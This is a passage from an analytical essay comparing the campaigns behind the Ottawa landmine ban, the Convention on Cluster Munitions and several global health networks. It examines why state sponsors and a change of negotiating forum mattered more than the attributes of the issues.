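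The deadline put Canada's reputation at risk, because few governments might come to the signing. It also gave other governments a date by which they had to decide. The Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of NGOs, backed Axworthy at once. In December the UN General Assembly urged states to negotiate a ban "as soon as possible". The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website gives the vote as 155 to none, with 10 abstentions.

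A core group of governments from several regions then began to meet informally. Austria circulated a first draft of the treaty within weeks of Axworthy's speech and revised it twice before the Oslo talks. Other governments hosted the meetings, which grew quickly.

| Date | Place and purpose | States |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 October 1996 | Ottawa, strategy | 50 participants, 24 observers |
| 12–14 February 1997 | Vienna, content of the treaty | 111 |
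| 24–25 April 1997 | Bonn, verification | 121 |
| 24–27 June 1997 | Brussels, declaration of support | 156 present, 97 signed |
| 1–18 September 1997 | Oslo, negotiation | 90 participants, 32 observers |
| 3–4 December 1997 | Ottawa, signing | 122 signed |

At the Brussels conference, 97 states signed a declaration calling for a comprehensive ban on using, making, storing and transferring the mines. Norway, which hosted the Oslo negotiations, gave a vote only to states that had endorsed the declaration and treated the rest as observers. Voting states could still argue about definitions and deadlines, but they had already accepted the aim of a ban. Norway's rules also allowed a two-thirds majority to settle any issue on which states could not reach consensus. China, Russia and India, which had been central to the CCW talks in Vienna, stayed away or only observed.

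### The American exceptions

The United States had also kept its distance, but on 18 August 1997 it announced that it would take part fully in the Oslo talks. According to Peace Magazine, near the end of the talks the United States wanted to keep using mines in Korea, keep systems that mix anti-personnel with anti-tank mines, get a nine-year delay, and be able to withdraw on 90 days' notice or in times of conflict.

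*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), written soon after the conference, notes that Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of these demands, but most delegations, especially those from heavily mined countries, would not. Delegates also reasoned that China and Russia would refuse any clear ban, so even a much weaker text would bring in only one of the three powers.

The voting rule worked against the United States. An exception needed a two-thirds majority, so if all 90 participants had voted, 31 could have blocked it. Velin believes that the African states, about a third of the participants, could have done this on their own. But her list names 26, so they would have needed a few allies, who were easy to find.

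On 16 September the American delegation asked for 24 hours to look for support. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned President Clinton late at night and suggested that the United States drop every demand except a long delay. The ICBL and the firmest supporters of a ban denounced the idea. Maslen and Herby report that delegates discussed a transition period for all states, but gave up on it because the United States did not think this would be enough for it to join early. The next day, according to RFE/RL (1997), the head of the American delegation, Eric Newsom, said he had found no support for his country's position. Delegates then approved the text in less than half an hour, and formally adopted it on 18 September.

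The conference never voted. Its chairman, Jakob Selebi of South Africa, could follow the position of most delegations without waiting for every objector to agree. According to Velin, the United States withdrew "rather than force a vote it knew it was going to lose".

In 1996, under consensus rules, opponents of strict landmine rules obtained a nine-year delay for even modest technical standards. When the United States asked for a nine-year delay at the 1997 Oslo conference, where other states could outvote it, it was refused despite its power. The comparison is imperfect because the states in Oslo had already chosen to support a ban, although the sponsors had designed the conference that way.

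Canada meets nearly all the criteria for a state champion. It named a total ban as its goal, convened other states, recruited new supporters and moved the issue to a forum where the ban could pass. It also accepted the ban for itself, destroying a stockpile of 92,551 mines in 1997, and pledged $100 million over five years to implement the treaty. This was a modest sacrifice for a country that did not expect an invasion. It is less clear whether Canada persisted against a great power. If Clinton had taken up Chrétien's suggestion and the conference had agreed, the treaty would have contained a long delay. Selebi and the African delegations deserve at least as much credit as Canada for keeping the text intact.

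Accounts of the process can easily give Canada too much credit. In her doctoral thesis on the campaign, *The Cascade of Global Norms*, Lemieux (2018) emphasizes leadership and trust between Canada's government and its NGO partners, but she interviewed only Canadian members of that coalition.

### Did the issue attract its sponsor?

An issue-attribute theorist can accept this history and still argue that sympathy for the victims attracted Canada, which took over a campaign that was already winning. More than forty states supported a ban before the CCW review ended. Belgium outlawed landmines in 1995. The United Nations list of conference documents includes a Chinese moratorium on exports and a Croatian one that also covered use and production. A campaigner told the Ottawa Citizen that landmines stood out because they cannot discriminate between their victims, whereas a machine gun "has a user".

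Political opportunity is probably a good explanation of why Canada chose landmines. Axworthy could see that dozens of governments already agreed with him, and no other weapon offered a comparable opportunity. It also fits the growth in support during 1997, some of which would have happened without Canada. Maslen and Herby list the press attention after the death of Princess Diana among the reasons for success in Oslo. She had campaigned against mines, and she died the day before the conference opened. The Nobel Peace Prize, which went to the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, came three weeks after the text was finished, so it cannot have influenced the text, though it may help explain the number of signatures. Human Rights Watch (2011), which helped to lead the campaign, recalls that 89 states adopted the treaty in September and that most campaigners hoped only to get those 89 to sign.

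A lack of sympathy does not explain the CCW result, because the delegates in Geneva knew what mines did to people. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996) lists a tribute to mine victims as the first agenda item of the meeting that adopted the weaker rules. A lack of time does not explain it either. Thirty years later, the CCW protocol still regulates anti-personnel mines without banning them, and Russia and China, which can block any change to it, have never joined the Ottawa ban. If supporters had stayed in the CCW, more sympathy would have led to more speeches and perhaps stricter technical standards, but almost certainly no ban.

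The comparison therefore shows that the issue's attributes were not enough and that the change of forum was necessary. It shows less about the sponsor's role, because Canada took the lead and left the CCW at almost the same time. Canada supported a ban inside the CCW and failed to get one, which suggests that a sponsor's goodwill achieves little when decisions require consensus. Somebody still had to convene the new forum. Austria, Belgium or Norway might have done so if Canada had not, since all three did much of the later work. But none of them had issued such an invitation in the five months after the CCW failed, and Axworthy's speech surprised many diplomats, who had not expected one.

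Critics could also object that sponsors who leave an inclusive forum, write their own rules and return with a finished treaty have excluded the states that disagree. An article in The Broker, a magazine on international development, defends the landmine and cluster munition coalitions. It argues that they gave up some procedural legitimacy for results and that their membership then grew, a defense that depends on whether the results were good.

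### Results without the great powers

During the Brussels conference, Australia warned that a ban without universal membership might become a "permanent partial solution". Membership has indeed remained partial. The treaty, which entered into force on 1 March 1999, now binds 162 states, but 35 remain outside it, including the United States, Russia, China and India.

Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which draws on the ICBL's annual Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 treaty members have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. Thirty-two have cleared all their known minefields. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

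Casualties fell too, but by an uncertain amount. Radio Canada International (2016) reported a fall from about 27,000 people a year to between 3,000 and 4,000. The earlier figure was a rough estimate and the later ones count recorded cases, so part of the drop may be due to a change in measurement. Fewer wars and more money for mine clearance would also have reduced casualties without a treaty, although the treaty helped to raise that money.

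The toll has since risen, and the ban has done least for people in places where armies and armed groups reject it. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty, had 1,891 and 1,602 of these casualties, half the total.

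The treaty may also have influenced some states that never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes the United States as having long behaved much like a member. It used the mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, gave none away until it supplied Ukraine in 2024, and paid more for clearance than any other country. Stigma may explain this restraint, but American forces may also have had little use for such mines in the wars they fought. In that case, the restraint required no sacrifice and would end when their needs changed. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that removes the geographic limits on American use, which shows that the restraint depended on each administration's choice.

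### The European withdrawals

Five members left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, the largest withdrawal from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their notices on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), and each notice took effect after six months. All five governments cited the threat from Russia, which uses the mines extensively in Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines again.

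The five states leaving the treaty were only 3% of its 166 members in 2025, and Lebanon has joined since, despite its recent war with Israel. Some of those leaving had been hesitant from the start. Finland came to Oslo only as an observer, asked for much more time to destroy its stocks, and did not join until 2012. Poland signed in 1997 but did not ratify until 2012. These governments had given up mines at a time when an invasion seemed unlikely, and they wanted them back when that changed.

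Treaties like the mine ban are supposed to hold when they become inconvenient, but for many members the ban has never been very inconvenient. Most of the 162 members have no powerful neighbor that might invade. If the states that feel the most need for a weapon leave as soon as the danger rises, the other states' staying is weaker evidence of durability than it looks. By 2025 the security of Russia's neighbors had changed but the injuries that mines cause had not, so the withdrawals fit an explanation based on the political setting better than one based on the issue's attributes.

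The treaty's withdrawal clause may have encouraged the five to leave early. In Oslo, states argued over whether to allow withdrawal, since governments would be most tempted to leave during a war, when the ban matters most. They settled on six months' notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end cannot leave. A government that fears invasion therefore has a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

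In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the Ottawa treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. The other members rejected the suspension in December and asked Ukraine to keep working with them. Landmine Monitor has since found that Ukraine is using antipersonnel mines.

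## Cluster munitions: Norway and the Oslo Process

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. These bomblets can hit civilians during an attack, and the ones that fail to explode stay dangerous for years, much as landmines do. In November 2006 Norway began organizing a treaty against cluster munitions outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an effort known as the Oslo Process, and 107 states adopted the text in Dublin eighteen months later.

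Norway had more to lose by sponsoring a ban than Canada had with landmines. It had a large stock of cluster munitions and a border with Russia, and in a war it would depend on NATO allies, many of which wanted to keep theirs. Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009) gives the fullest account of why Norway went ahead. Borrie is a sympathetic source, as Norway paid for his research and he had urged governments at a March 2006 meeting to be ready to leave the CCW.

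### Why Norway

Norway's parliament asked the government in June 2001 to support international efforts toward a ban on cluster munitions. The government of Kjell Magne Bondevik, which took office that October, showed little enthusiasm. The issue might have faded, but in October 2002 two aircraft on a joint exercise dropped cluster bombs at a Norwegian test range, and one landed about 300 meters short of the target and the other 400 meters past it. The defense minister had not known about the exercise, and parliament held hearings. The armed forces then scrapped their old air-dropped cluster bombs but kept 53,000 artillery shells, which they called "cargo ammunition" and described as a different kind of weapon.

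In June 2005 the ethics council of Norway's state oil fund advised dropping companies that made key parts of cluster weapons, and the government agreed. The state was now refusing to invest in companies that made a weapon very similar to one its own army kept.

Three left-wing and centrist parties won a majority that September. Their governing agreement promised to "work for the introduction of an international ban on cluster bombs". The new foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre (now prime minister, and behind a 2026 initiative on frontier AI), had run the Norwegian Red Cross. Grethe Østern, who worked there, had told him about the harm the weapons did. In March 2006 the foreign ministry set up a special project to carry out the promise. Steffen Kongstad, a diplomat who had worked on the landmine treaty, led it.

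Østern had meanwhile moved to Norwegian People's Aid, an NGO that clears mines. She and a television reporter, Tormod Strand, established that the army's cargo ammunition was a cluster munition after all. Much of it carried the M85, an Israeli-made bomblet that British forces had fired in Iraq in 2003. On 13 June 2006, after Strand's reports and a campaign by NGOs, the defense minister announced a temporary moratorium on the shells and promised new tests.

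The army's standard allowed no more than 1% of bomblets to fail. In September its scientists fired 192 shells containing 9,408 bomblets, and 104 of them, or 1.11%, did not explode. Israel had just used the M85 in its war with Hizbullah in southern Lebanon. One of the scientists, Ove Dullum, went there with Østern in late October and estimated that 5% to 10% of the M85s had failed. If each of Norway's 53,000 shells held 49 bomblets, as the tested ones did, firing them all would leave about 29,000 unexploded bomblets at the test rate, but between 130,000 and 260,000 at the rates Dullum estimated.

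The government acted before it had his findings. Støre told parliament on 24 October that Norway would lead work on a ban, and on 3 November the government extended the moratorium until an international ban was in place.

Norway differed from other governments in its domestic politics. It had a majority government with a written promise to keep, ministers and officials who knew the subject, and campaigners who had exposed a contradiction in its policy. An issue-attribute theorist would instead stress the war in Lebanon, where Israel fired some four million submunitions and left as many as a million unexploded, according to a UN estimate given by the Monitor. Pictures from the war certainly helped Norway find partners, but the coalition's promise, the special project and the first moratorium all came before it, and other governments saw the same pictures. Belgium had even banned cluster munitions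 by law in February 2006, yet its diplomats showed no wish to lead an international effort. Sweden had been active in the CCW, but the government that took office after an election in September 2006 was less interested.

### The break with the CCW

The CCW held its five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 7 to 17 November 2006. By The Monitor's count, 26 states supported a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement on cluster munitions. The United Kingdom negotiated a rival text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. That text provided only for another meeting of experts, on how existing law applied and how reliable the weapons were. The conference adopted the British text, and Mexico formally dissociated itself from the result.

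Supporters of a ban also had a veto, and several of them discussed over lunch whether to withhold consensus unless the conference agreed to some kind of mandate on cluster munitions. But while a veto could have stopped the British proposal, it could not have started the negotiations they wanted.

Norway had expected the failure in Geneva. It kept its name off the proposal for CCW negotiations to avoid being tied to that forum, and Borrie describes its plan for a separate process as "very un-secret". Norway therefore already wanted a ban when the Geneva talks failed, but the failure gave other governments a reason to join it outside the CCW. On 17 November, according to The Monitor, Støre announced that Norway would hold a conference to start work on a treaty. The head of the American delegation said Washington was "disappointed".

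Kongstad and a deputy minister, Raymond Johansen, ran the initiative day to day. Støre supplied the political authority, backing the project while some officials in the foreign and defense ministries worried about its effect on Norway's alliances. He also lobbied other governments himself. He particularly wanted Britain to attend, because its presence would make it harder for others to call the process hostile to NATO. When he opened the conference, he spoke of ending unacceptable suffering and did not use the words "ban" or "prohibition".

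### From Oslo to Dublin

The organizers had hoped for about 30 governments at the first meeting, and 49 came. The Monitor's figures show how participation grew.

| Date | Place and purpose | States |
|---|---|---|
| 22–23 February 2007 | Oslo, declaration of aims | 49 present, 46 endorsed |
| 23–25 May 2007 | Lima, first draft | 67 |
| 5–7 December 2007 | Vienna, revised draft | 138 |
| 18–22 February 2008 | Wellington, text for negotiation | 106 present, 82 endorsed |
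| 19–30 May 2008 | Dublin, negotiation | 107 participants, 20 observers |
| 3–4 December 2008 | Oslo, signing | 94 signed |

The Oslo Declaration committed states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 that would prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". A state could read this as a ban on all cluster munitions or only on the worst ones, and Kongstad resisted attempts to settle the question. Canada had been much more specific in 1996, when it called for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. The first requirement of a state champion is to name a specific limit, and strictly speaking, Norway did not meet it until the later drafts. But the vague wording meant that France, Germany and the United Kingdom could all endorse the declaration, and only Japan, Poland and Romania refused. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed away throughout.

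A core group of Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru wrote the drafts. In most UN negotiations, disputed passages stay in the text in square brackets until somebody gives way. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, explains that the core group instead revised its own draft after each conference, based on its judgment of where opinion lay. The Lima draft exempted weapons whose submunitions can detect and attack individual targets. The Vienna draft replaced that exemption with a blank space, so any state that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for it.

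Several governments argued for submunitions that destroy themselves if they fail to explode on impact, such as the M85. At the Vienna conference, Norwegian People's Aid, Norway's defense research institute and a British bomb disposal expert presented a joint report on the M85. It combined the Norwegian tests with ground surveys in Lebanon and contradicted claims that 99% of the bomblets would explode. Norway was especially well placed to make this case because it had a test range, which NGOs lacked, and because it owned the M85, so no one could accuse it of attacking a weapon it had never needed.

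The participants changed too. Most of the states at the Oslo meeting were developed countries and CCW members. Later meetings drew many governments from Africa, Asia and Latin America, including some whose people were living with unexploded bomblets. These governments generally cared more about the harm than about the weapon's military uses. The United Nations Development Programme helped developing countries to attend. By the time a vote was possible, the sponsors had assembled participants much more sympathetic to their aims than those in the CCW.

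Opposition was strongest in Wellington. A self-described "like-minded" group, mostly US allies, asked for exemptions, for a transition period in which they could keep banned weapons, and for protection in joint operations with states outside the treaty. They complained that the chairs were ignoring them. The conference sent the draft to Dublin unchanged and attached their proposals in a separate document. Only states that endorsed the draft as the basis for negotiation could participate fully in Dublin.

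The rules of the Dublin conference required a two-thirds majority to amend the core group's draft. If all 107 participants had voted, the like-minded states, which wanted to weaken the draft, would have needed 72 votes, and 36 votes against could have stopped them.

On 28 May the conference's president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, presented a compromise text. Seventy-one states spoke in favor with varying enthusiasm, none said it could not accept the text, and the conference adopted it without a vote on 30 May.

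The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans almost every type of cluster munition that armies had used. It exempts explosive weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices that destroy or disable it if it fails. Dullum had suggested the weight requirement. The exemption let the like-minded states keep some advanced weapons, but not the M85. They gave up the transition period but got what they wanted on joint operations, where Canada led the argument.

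### Canada changes sides

The draft treaty forbade members to assist anyone in doing anything it prohibited. The landmine treaty contains nearly the same clause. But The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011) explains that some governments worried about how the clause would affect joint military operations with countries outside the treaty. For example, a Canadian officer who planned a mission with American forces might be breaking the law if American aircraft then dropped cluster bombs.

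In Wellington, Canada and eleven other states listed situations that concerned them in joint operations. Negotiators in Dublin responded with Article 21, which lets members take part in joint operations with states that may use cluster munitions. Canada (2011) called the issue a "red line" in a statement to other members and noted that the article built on a Canadian text. Canada's first version would have barred a member's forces only from firing or dropping the weapons themselves. The final version also bars them from making, stockpiling or transferring the weapons, and from expressly requesting their use when they alone control the choice of munition. It also requires member governments to discourage their allies from using the weapons. The Cluster Munition Coalition, the campaign's alliance of NGOs, still regarded the article as a serious weakness.

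Canada had a mixed record on the treaty. The head of its delegation, Earl Turcotte, was the first to announce support from the floor at the first Oslo conference, while NATO governments were hesitating over the declaration. Canada also signed the treaty on the first day. But it hosted none of the main conferences, and its largest contribution to the text narrowed what the treaty prohibited. It does not pass the test for a champion, although its foreign minister, Mélanie Joly, claimed in a statement that Canada had "championed the adoption" of the convention (quoted in Turcotte 2023, *Time to root out loopholes in Canada's cluster munitions laws*).

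Turcotte thinks Canada later retreated even from its position in the negotiations. He told The Catholic Register (*Canada turns blind eye to cluster bomb treaty*) that Canada's bill to implement the treaty misrepresented what Canada and its partners had sought. According to Ceasefire.ca's *Respected Canadian negotiator removed from disarmament talks, resigns*, the foreign ministry had taken him off the work in 2011 after American officials complained that he was too aggressive.

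A Canadian official, Sabine Nolke, told a parliamentary committee that Canada could not have signed without Article 21 because of its extensive security cooperation with the United States (openparliament.ca). This can't be the whole explanation, because Canada was also a close American ally in 1997, when it defied Washington over landmines. A Conservative government had since replaced the Liberals, in 2006, and Canadian troops were fighting beside Americans in Afghanistan. We can't tell from this case which change mattered more.

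Knowing which country sponsored one ban was little help in predicting which would sponsor the next. Norway's own record supports this conclusion. Under Bondevik, it had the same humanitarian tradition and oil wealth as when it later launched the Oslo Process, as well as a request from parliament, but it did little. The government in office and its current commitments are therefore a better guide to future champions than the country's reputation.

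### The British reversal

The United Kingdom moved in the opposite direction. It used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, and in November 2006 it wrote the mandate that kept the CCW from negotiating. When the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, accepted Støre's invitation to Oslo, she insisted that Britain did not want a parallel track to the CCW, and underlined "not" and "parallel" by hand. But on 28 May 2008, two days before the Dublin conference adopted the treaty, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions.

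The political scientist Margarita Petrova attributes this to "rhetorical entrapment". A government that defends a policy by appealing to a public standard lets critics test the policy against that standard. If the policy doesn't meet it, the government has to change the policy or admit that the standard was never the real reason for it. Petrova adds that the prospect of praise for leadership then made change more attractive.

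British officials had made several commitments of this kind. They said for years that their use of cluster munitions balanced military needs against harm to civilians. In 2005 Brian Rappert, an academic working with the NGO Landmine Action, searched government documents and found that Britain had gathered no information of its own on that harm, so it had no basis for the claim. In March 2005 officials told the CCW that no more than 1% of their M85 bomblets would fail. Landmine Action then used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the results of the army's tests in Norway, which showed a failure rate of 2.3%. In Oslo Britain promised to ban weapons that caused unacceptable harm, intending to give up its older models and keep the M85. Ten months later, the report presented in Vienna made it very hard to argue that the M85 was acceptable.

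Petrova's explanation fits the sequence well, but it is not the only one that does. The cabinet had been divided from the start. Hilary Benn, the minister for international development, questioned the policy in a letter that leaked in November 2006 and worked to persuade the foreign and defense ministries to accept the Oslo Declaration. Article 21 also removed one of the main drawbacks of joining by letting British forces continue to operate with American ones. Benn's side might have won for these reasons without any trap.

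Entrapment also depends on a government having made a commitment. Borrie notes that at the end of 2005 China and Russia still did not acknowledge that cluster munitions caused a humanitarian problem, so critics had no commitment to hold them to. Entrapment also requires a moment when the government must choose. Britain had defended its claims in the CCW for years despite growing evidence against them, because talks there never reached a decision. The Oslo Process set a deadline, when Britain would have to sign or publicly refuse.

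### A second landmine treaty?

The Oslo Process succeeded with a sponsor and a forum much like those of the landmine campaign, but it is only a weak second confirmation of the same theory because the two causes had so much else in common. Both weapons leave behind explosives that maim civilians after a war, and survivors of both can describe their injuries to diplomats. Rutherford, a landmine survivor and political scientist, points out that the cluster munitions treaty reused some of the language of the Ottawa treaty and that many of the same advocates led the campaign. Kongstad was one of several Norwegian officials who had worked on both, and the core group modeled its first draft on the earlier treaty.

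The two cases therefore cannot show what a sponsor could do for a cause whose victims are hypothetical.

The cluster munitions case gives some support to the state-champion explanation. The Cluster Munition Coalition had documented injuries in Afghanistan and Iraq, but it made little progress in international talks from its launch in November 2003 until late 2006. A witness before the Senate of Canada said the Oslo Process then took fifteen months to produce a treaty text. The war in Lebanon came just before this change, so Norway's role cannot fully explain it, but sympathy after the war did not lead the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to agree to negotiations.

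The campaign also involved the public less than the landmine campaign had. Its members described it as top-heavy, with few national branches, and it concentrated on officials and the media. It evidently did not need a large public movement once a government was in charge, though existing public hostility to landmines may have helped. Cluster munitions were a difficult target because NATO planners had long valued them as a defense against larger Soviet forces, and several European governments had to give up weapons that their armies wanted to keep.

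### The 2011 protocol

The convention took effect on 1 August 2010, but talks on cluster munitions continued in the CCW. By its review conference in November 2011, negotiators had drafted a protocol that would ban cluster munitions made before 1980 and allow many newer ones. Its supporters included the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea. They could argue that even a modest rule would do some good if it bound states that would never join the convention. Nash (2011), who had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, accepts in *We are all Costa Ricans today* that some of them sincerely believed the protocol would prevent harm. The coalition feared that a new agreement permitting these weapons would make them respectable again.

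Norway, Mexico and Austria worked with the Red Cross, UN agencies and campaigners to keep about fifty states united against the draft protocol on cluster munitions. Costa Rica rejected the draft on behalf of those states, and the protocol failed for lack of consensus.

Nash credits clear aims and solidarity, but the consensus rule explains much of the outcome. Any one of the fifty states could have blocked the protocol alone, though numbers made it easier to withstand pressure from Washington, Moscow and Beijing. The rule that had prevented a ban in 2006 protected the ban in 2011 because it favors whichever side is content with existing law, which the ban's sponsors had changed in Dublin. Norway was still defending the ban against great powers three years after the signing, a persistence that would have been hard to detect in 2008.

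The convention now has 112 members. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, and because the protocol was defeated, its weaker restrictions do not bind them either. In 2023 the United States began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine.

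## Comparative studies of health and human security campaigns

The landmine and cluster munition campaigns both succeeded, but researchers who compare several campaigns can include some that did badly. The largest such comparison covers global health, where campaigners compete for attention and money as well as treaties. Researchers studying human security organizations instead asked the people who select campaigns how they decide.

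### Six health networks in three pairs

A global health network connects people and organizations concerned with one health problem, and may include governments, UN agencies and NGOs. In *A framework on the emergence and effectiveness of global health networks*, Shiffman, Quissell and colleagues (2016) paired six of these networks: tuberculosis with pneumonia, maternal survival with newborn survival, and tobacco with alcohol. In each pair, the first problem had received far more policy attention, although by their account it caused no more illness and death than the second. If two problems are alike in type and severity, something else should explain why governments did more about one of them.

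The researchers looked for that explanation among ten factors in three categories. Issue characteristics are the problem's severity, its tractability (whether a workable solution exists) and the kind of people it affects. Network and actor features are leadership, governance, composition and framing. The policy environment consists of allies and opponents, funding, and norms such as the UN's development goals.

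Each network had its own case study, based on process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs the sequence of decisions to see whether a supposed cause operated when and where it should have. The alcohol study, Schmitz's *The Global Health Network on Alcohol Control* (2016), drew on more than 500 documents and on interviews with 31 people in 2011 and 2012. Twenty of them belonged to the network, so much of the testimony came from people with a reason to think their work had mattered.

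Shiffman (2017), in *Four Challenges That Global Health Networks Face*, rated the networks and the priority that each problem had reached.

| Problem | Agreed framing | Coalition | Governance | Global priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | Relatively cohesive | Broad | Largely cohesive | Strong |
| Pneumonia | Contested | Narrow and unstable | Fragmented | Moderate |
| Maternal deaths | Cohesive | Broad | Cohesive | Strong |
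| Newborn deaths | Cohesive, not yet persuasive | Narrow but broadening | Cohesive | Moderate but growing |
| Tobacco | Cohesive | Relatively broad | Largely cohesive | Strong |
| Alcohol | Contested | Narrow | Fragmented | Weak |

Framing and coalition differ in the expected direction in all three pairs, and Shiffman and Schmitz (2016) give these two the most weight among network features. They conclude that networks do best when their members agree on the problem and its solution and recruit allies outside the health sector. These two aims conflict, since every new ally brings another view of the problem. On the policy environment, they find that development goals help some networks. On issue characteristics, they find that the number of deaths and memories of earlier failures matter. They do not rank the three categories and regard networks as only one of many influences.

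The pairs fit poorly with the claim in issue-attribute theory that innocent, helpless victims attract support. Newborns are as innocent and helpless as any victims, and American University (2016) puts their deaths in low-income countries at more than 2.5 million a year. Yet mothers received more attention. By Shiffman's figures, donors gave $3.0 billion for maternal health in 2014 alone, but only $613 million specifically for newborns in all the years up to 2010, excluding research. Pneumonia also received less attention than tuberculosis, although campaigners presented it as the leading killer of children. People had long feared tuberculosis as a threat to society, and it had its own medical specialty. Fear for oneself may sometimes move governments more than sympathy does. If so, campaigners on AI catastrophe would have better prospects than Keck and Sikkink's criteria suggest.

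A defender of the theory could answer that neither pair has a culprit. Campaigners can't shame bacteria, and no company causes most deaths in childbirth. These pairs therefore test the claim about vulnerable victims but not the claim about causal chains.

Maternal deaths also allow a comparison over time. Advocates launched an initiative in 1987 and then spent years disputing whether skilled help at every birth or emergency care should come first. Many women's rights groups stayed away because they disliked the name "safe motherhood", which defined women by reproduction. In the mid-2000s the leading advocates settled on a package that included both kinds of care and began to present the deaths as a matter of women's rights. Pledges for women's and children's health then reached an estimated $40 billion, though not all of it was new money. The way women died had not changed, so the attributes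 of the problem can't explain the increase in support. But the political setting improved at the same time as the network, because governments were falling behind on a UN goal for maternal health, which put pressure on them to act whatever the advocates said.

### Tobacco and alcohol

The third pair, tobacco and alcohol, is the most useful here because only the tobacco campaign won a treaty. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, the first treaty negotiated under its auspices. The 2010 Global Strategy on alcohol recommends policies but is not binding, and it came with no budget of its own. Schmitz reports that fewer than a third of WHO's members had a national alcohol policy by 2013. Hawkins (2016) found few signs that governments were willing to negotiate an alcohol treaty.

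The attributes of the two issues favor tobacco control over alcohol control. Gneiting (2016), in *What explains advocacy success in setting global agendas?*, names two differences that advocates could not easily change: smoking causes disease more directly, and no amount of smoking is healthy. The Institute of Alcohol Studies also sees the main difference as the possibility that drinking is safe at low levels, which the alcohol industry often brings up. The Institute attributes about 5.4 million deaths a year to tobacco and 3.3 million to alcohol, so the two are less evenly matched on severity than the design assumes.

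Gneiting, who worked on the project, separates attributes like these from those people assign to a problem, such as who is morally responsible for it. This sensibly answers whether attributes are found or made, but framing explains less about the tobacco and alcohol campaigns than it first seems to. Tobacco campaigners called the industry the "vector" of the disease, as a mosquito is for malaria, and alcohol researchers used the same term for the alcohol industry. Both groups refused to work with companies. The difference was that alcohol campaigners had rivals who defined the problem as a few people's addiction or bad behavior, and the campaigners could neither persuade nor outnumber these rivals.

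Governments once considered alcohol a suitable subject for international rules. Temperance movements won treaties to restrict its sale in colonial Africa, and between 1914 and 1933 Russia, Norway, Finland and the United States all tried prohibition. Alcohol did much the same harm then as it does now. The failure of prohibition later made any strict alcohol policy look foolish, and the memory of that failure is as much a part of the political setting as of the problem.

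The project's framework has no separate category for state champions. It counts a government that takes up a cause either as an ally in the policy environment or as a member of the network. Marten and Smith (2017) object in *State Support* that this underplays the role of states, which negotiated, paid for and approved the tobacco treaty. They describe Canada as a strong supporter, and Brazil and Thailand as countries that used the treaty to gain influence abroad and secure their tobacco policies at home. States also funded and directed WHO to help create the Framework Convention Alliance, the coalition of NGOs that campaigned for the treaty.

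Shiffman's reply, *Agency, Structure and the Power of Global Health Networks* (2018), accepts that states matter most but rejects the claim that their support is a prerequisite, which researchers would have to demonstrate. He finds it plausible that carrying out national policy requires state support, but suspects that a network can put a neglected and uncontroversial subject on the agenda without much initial interest from states. This fits the division of labor seen in weapons campaigns. Marten and Smith's argument remains strongest for treaties, which are controversial and involve more than setting an agenda.

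Alcohol also had state sponsors, but their efforts did not amount to sponsoring a treaty. In 2004 the Nordic countries began regional consultations on a resolution to revive the subject at WHO, and Iceland later brokered a compromise. Thailand, which had backed the tobacco treaty, complained that the alcohol effort was not ambitious enough. During the final negotiations an American campaigner, George Hacker, spent four months in Geneva briefing delegations. When his colleagues noticed that some translations left the industry's role ambiguous, Thailand and New Zealand had the text corrected. The World Medical Association called for a treaty in 2005 and *The Lancet* did so in 2007, but neither could convene governments to write one.

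The forum does not explain the difference, because both issues went through WHO's assembly, which can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote under WHO's constitution. But a state that pays a large part of an organization's budget can block work there without a veto. In the early 1980s, when researchers wanted WHO to examine the marketing of alcohol, the Reagan administration threatened to withhold American funding. WHO cancelled the work in 1983, and alcohol disappeared from the assembly's agenda for more than a decade.

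### Ten factors and three pairs

Tobacco had a shorter causal chain, a broader coalition and governments that wanted a treaty, so its success fits every theory under discussion. The other pairs might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but there are only three pairs and ten factors. If none of the factors had any effect and each favored one problem in each pair at random, any given factor would favor the more successful problem in all three pairs one time in eight. At least one of the ten would do so about 74% of the time. The real factors tend to be correlated, which lowers this figure but makes it harder to identify which of them contributed to success.

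Process tracing helps because a factor whose rating matched the outcome by coincidence would not usually have led to a traceable series of decisions, as the American threat to WHO's budget did. The broad tobacco coalition is harder to interpret. The Framework Convention Alliance dates from 1999, when governments were already preparing the treaty, and it grew from 60 organizations to about 500, largely after governments had adopted the treaty. If Marten and Smith are right about who helped set up the alliance, the coalition was partly a result of the treaty process it is supposed to explain.

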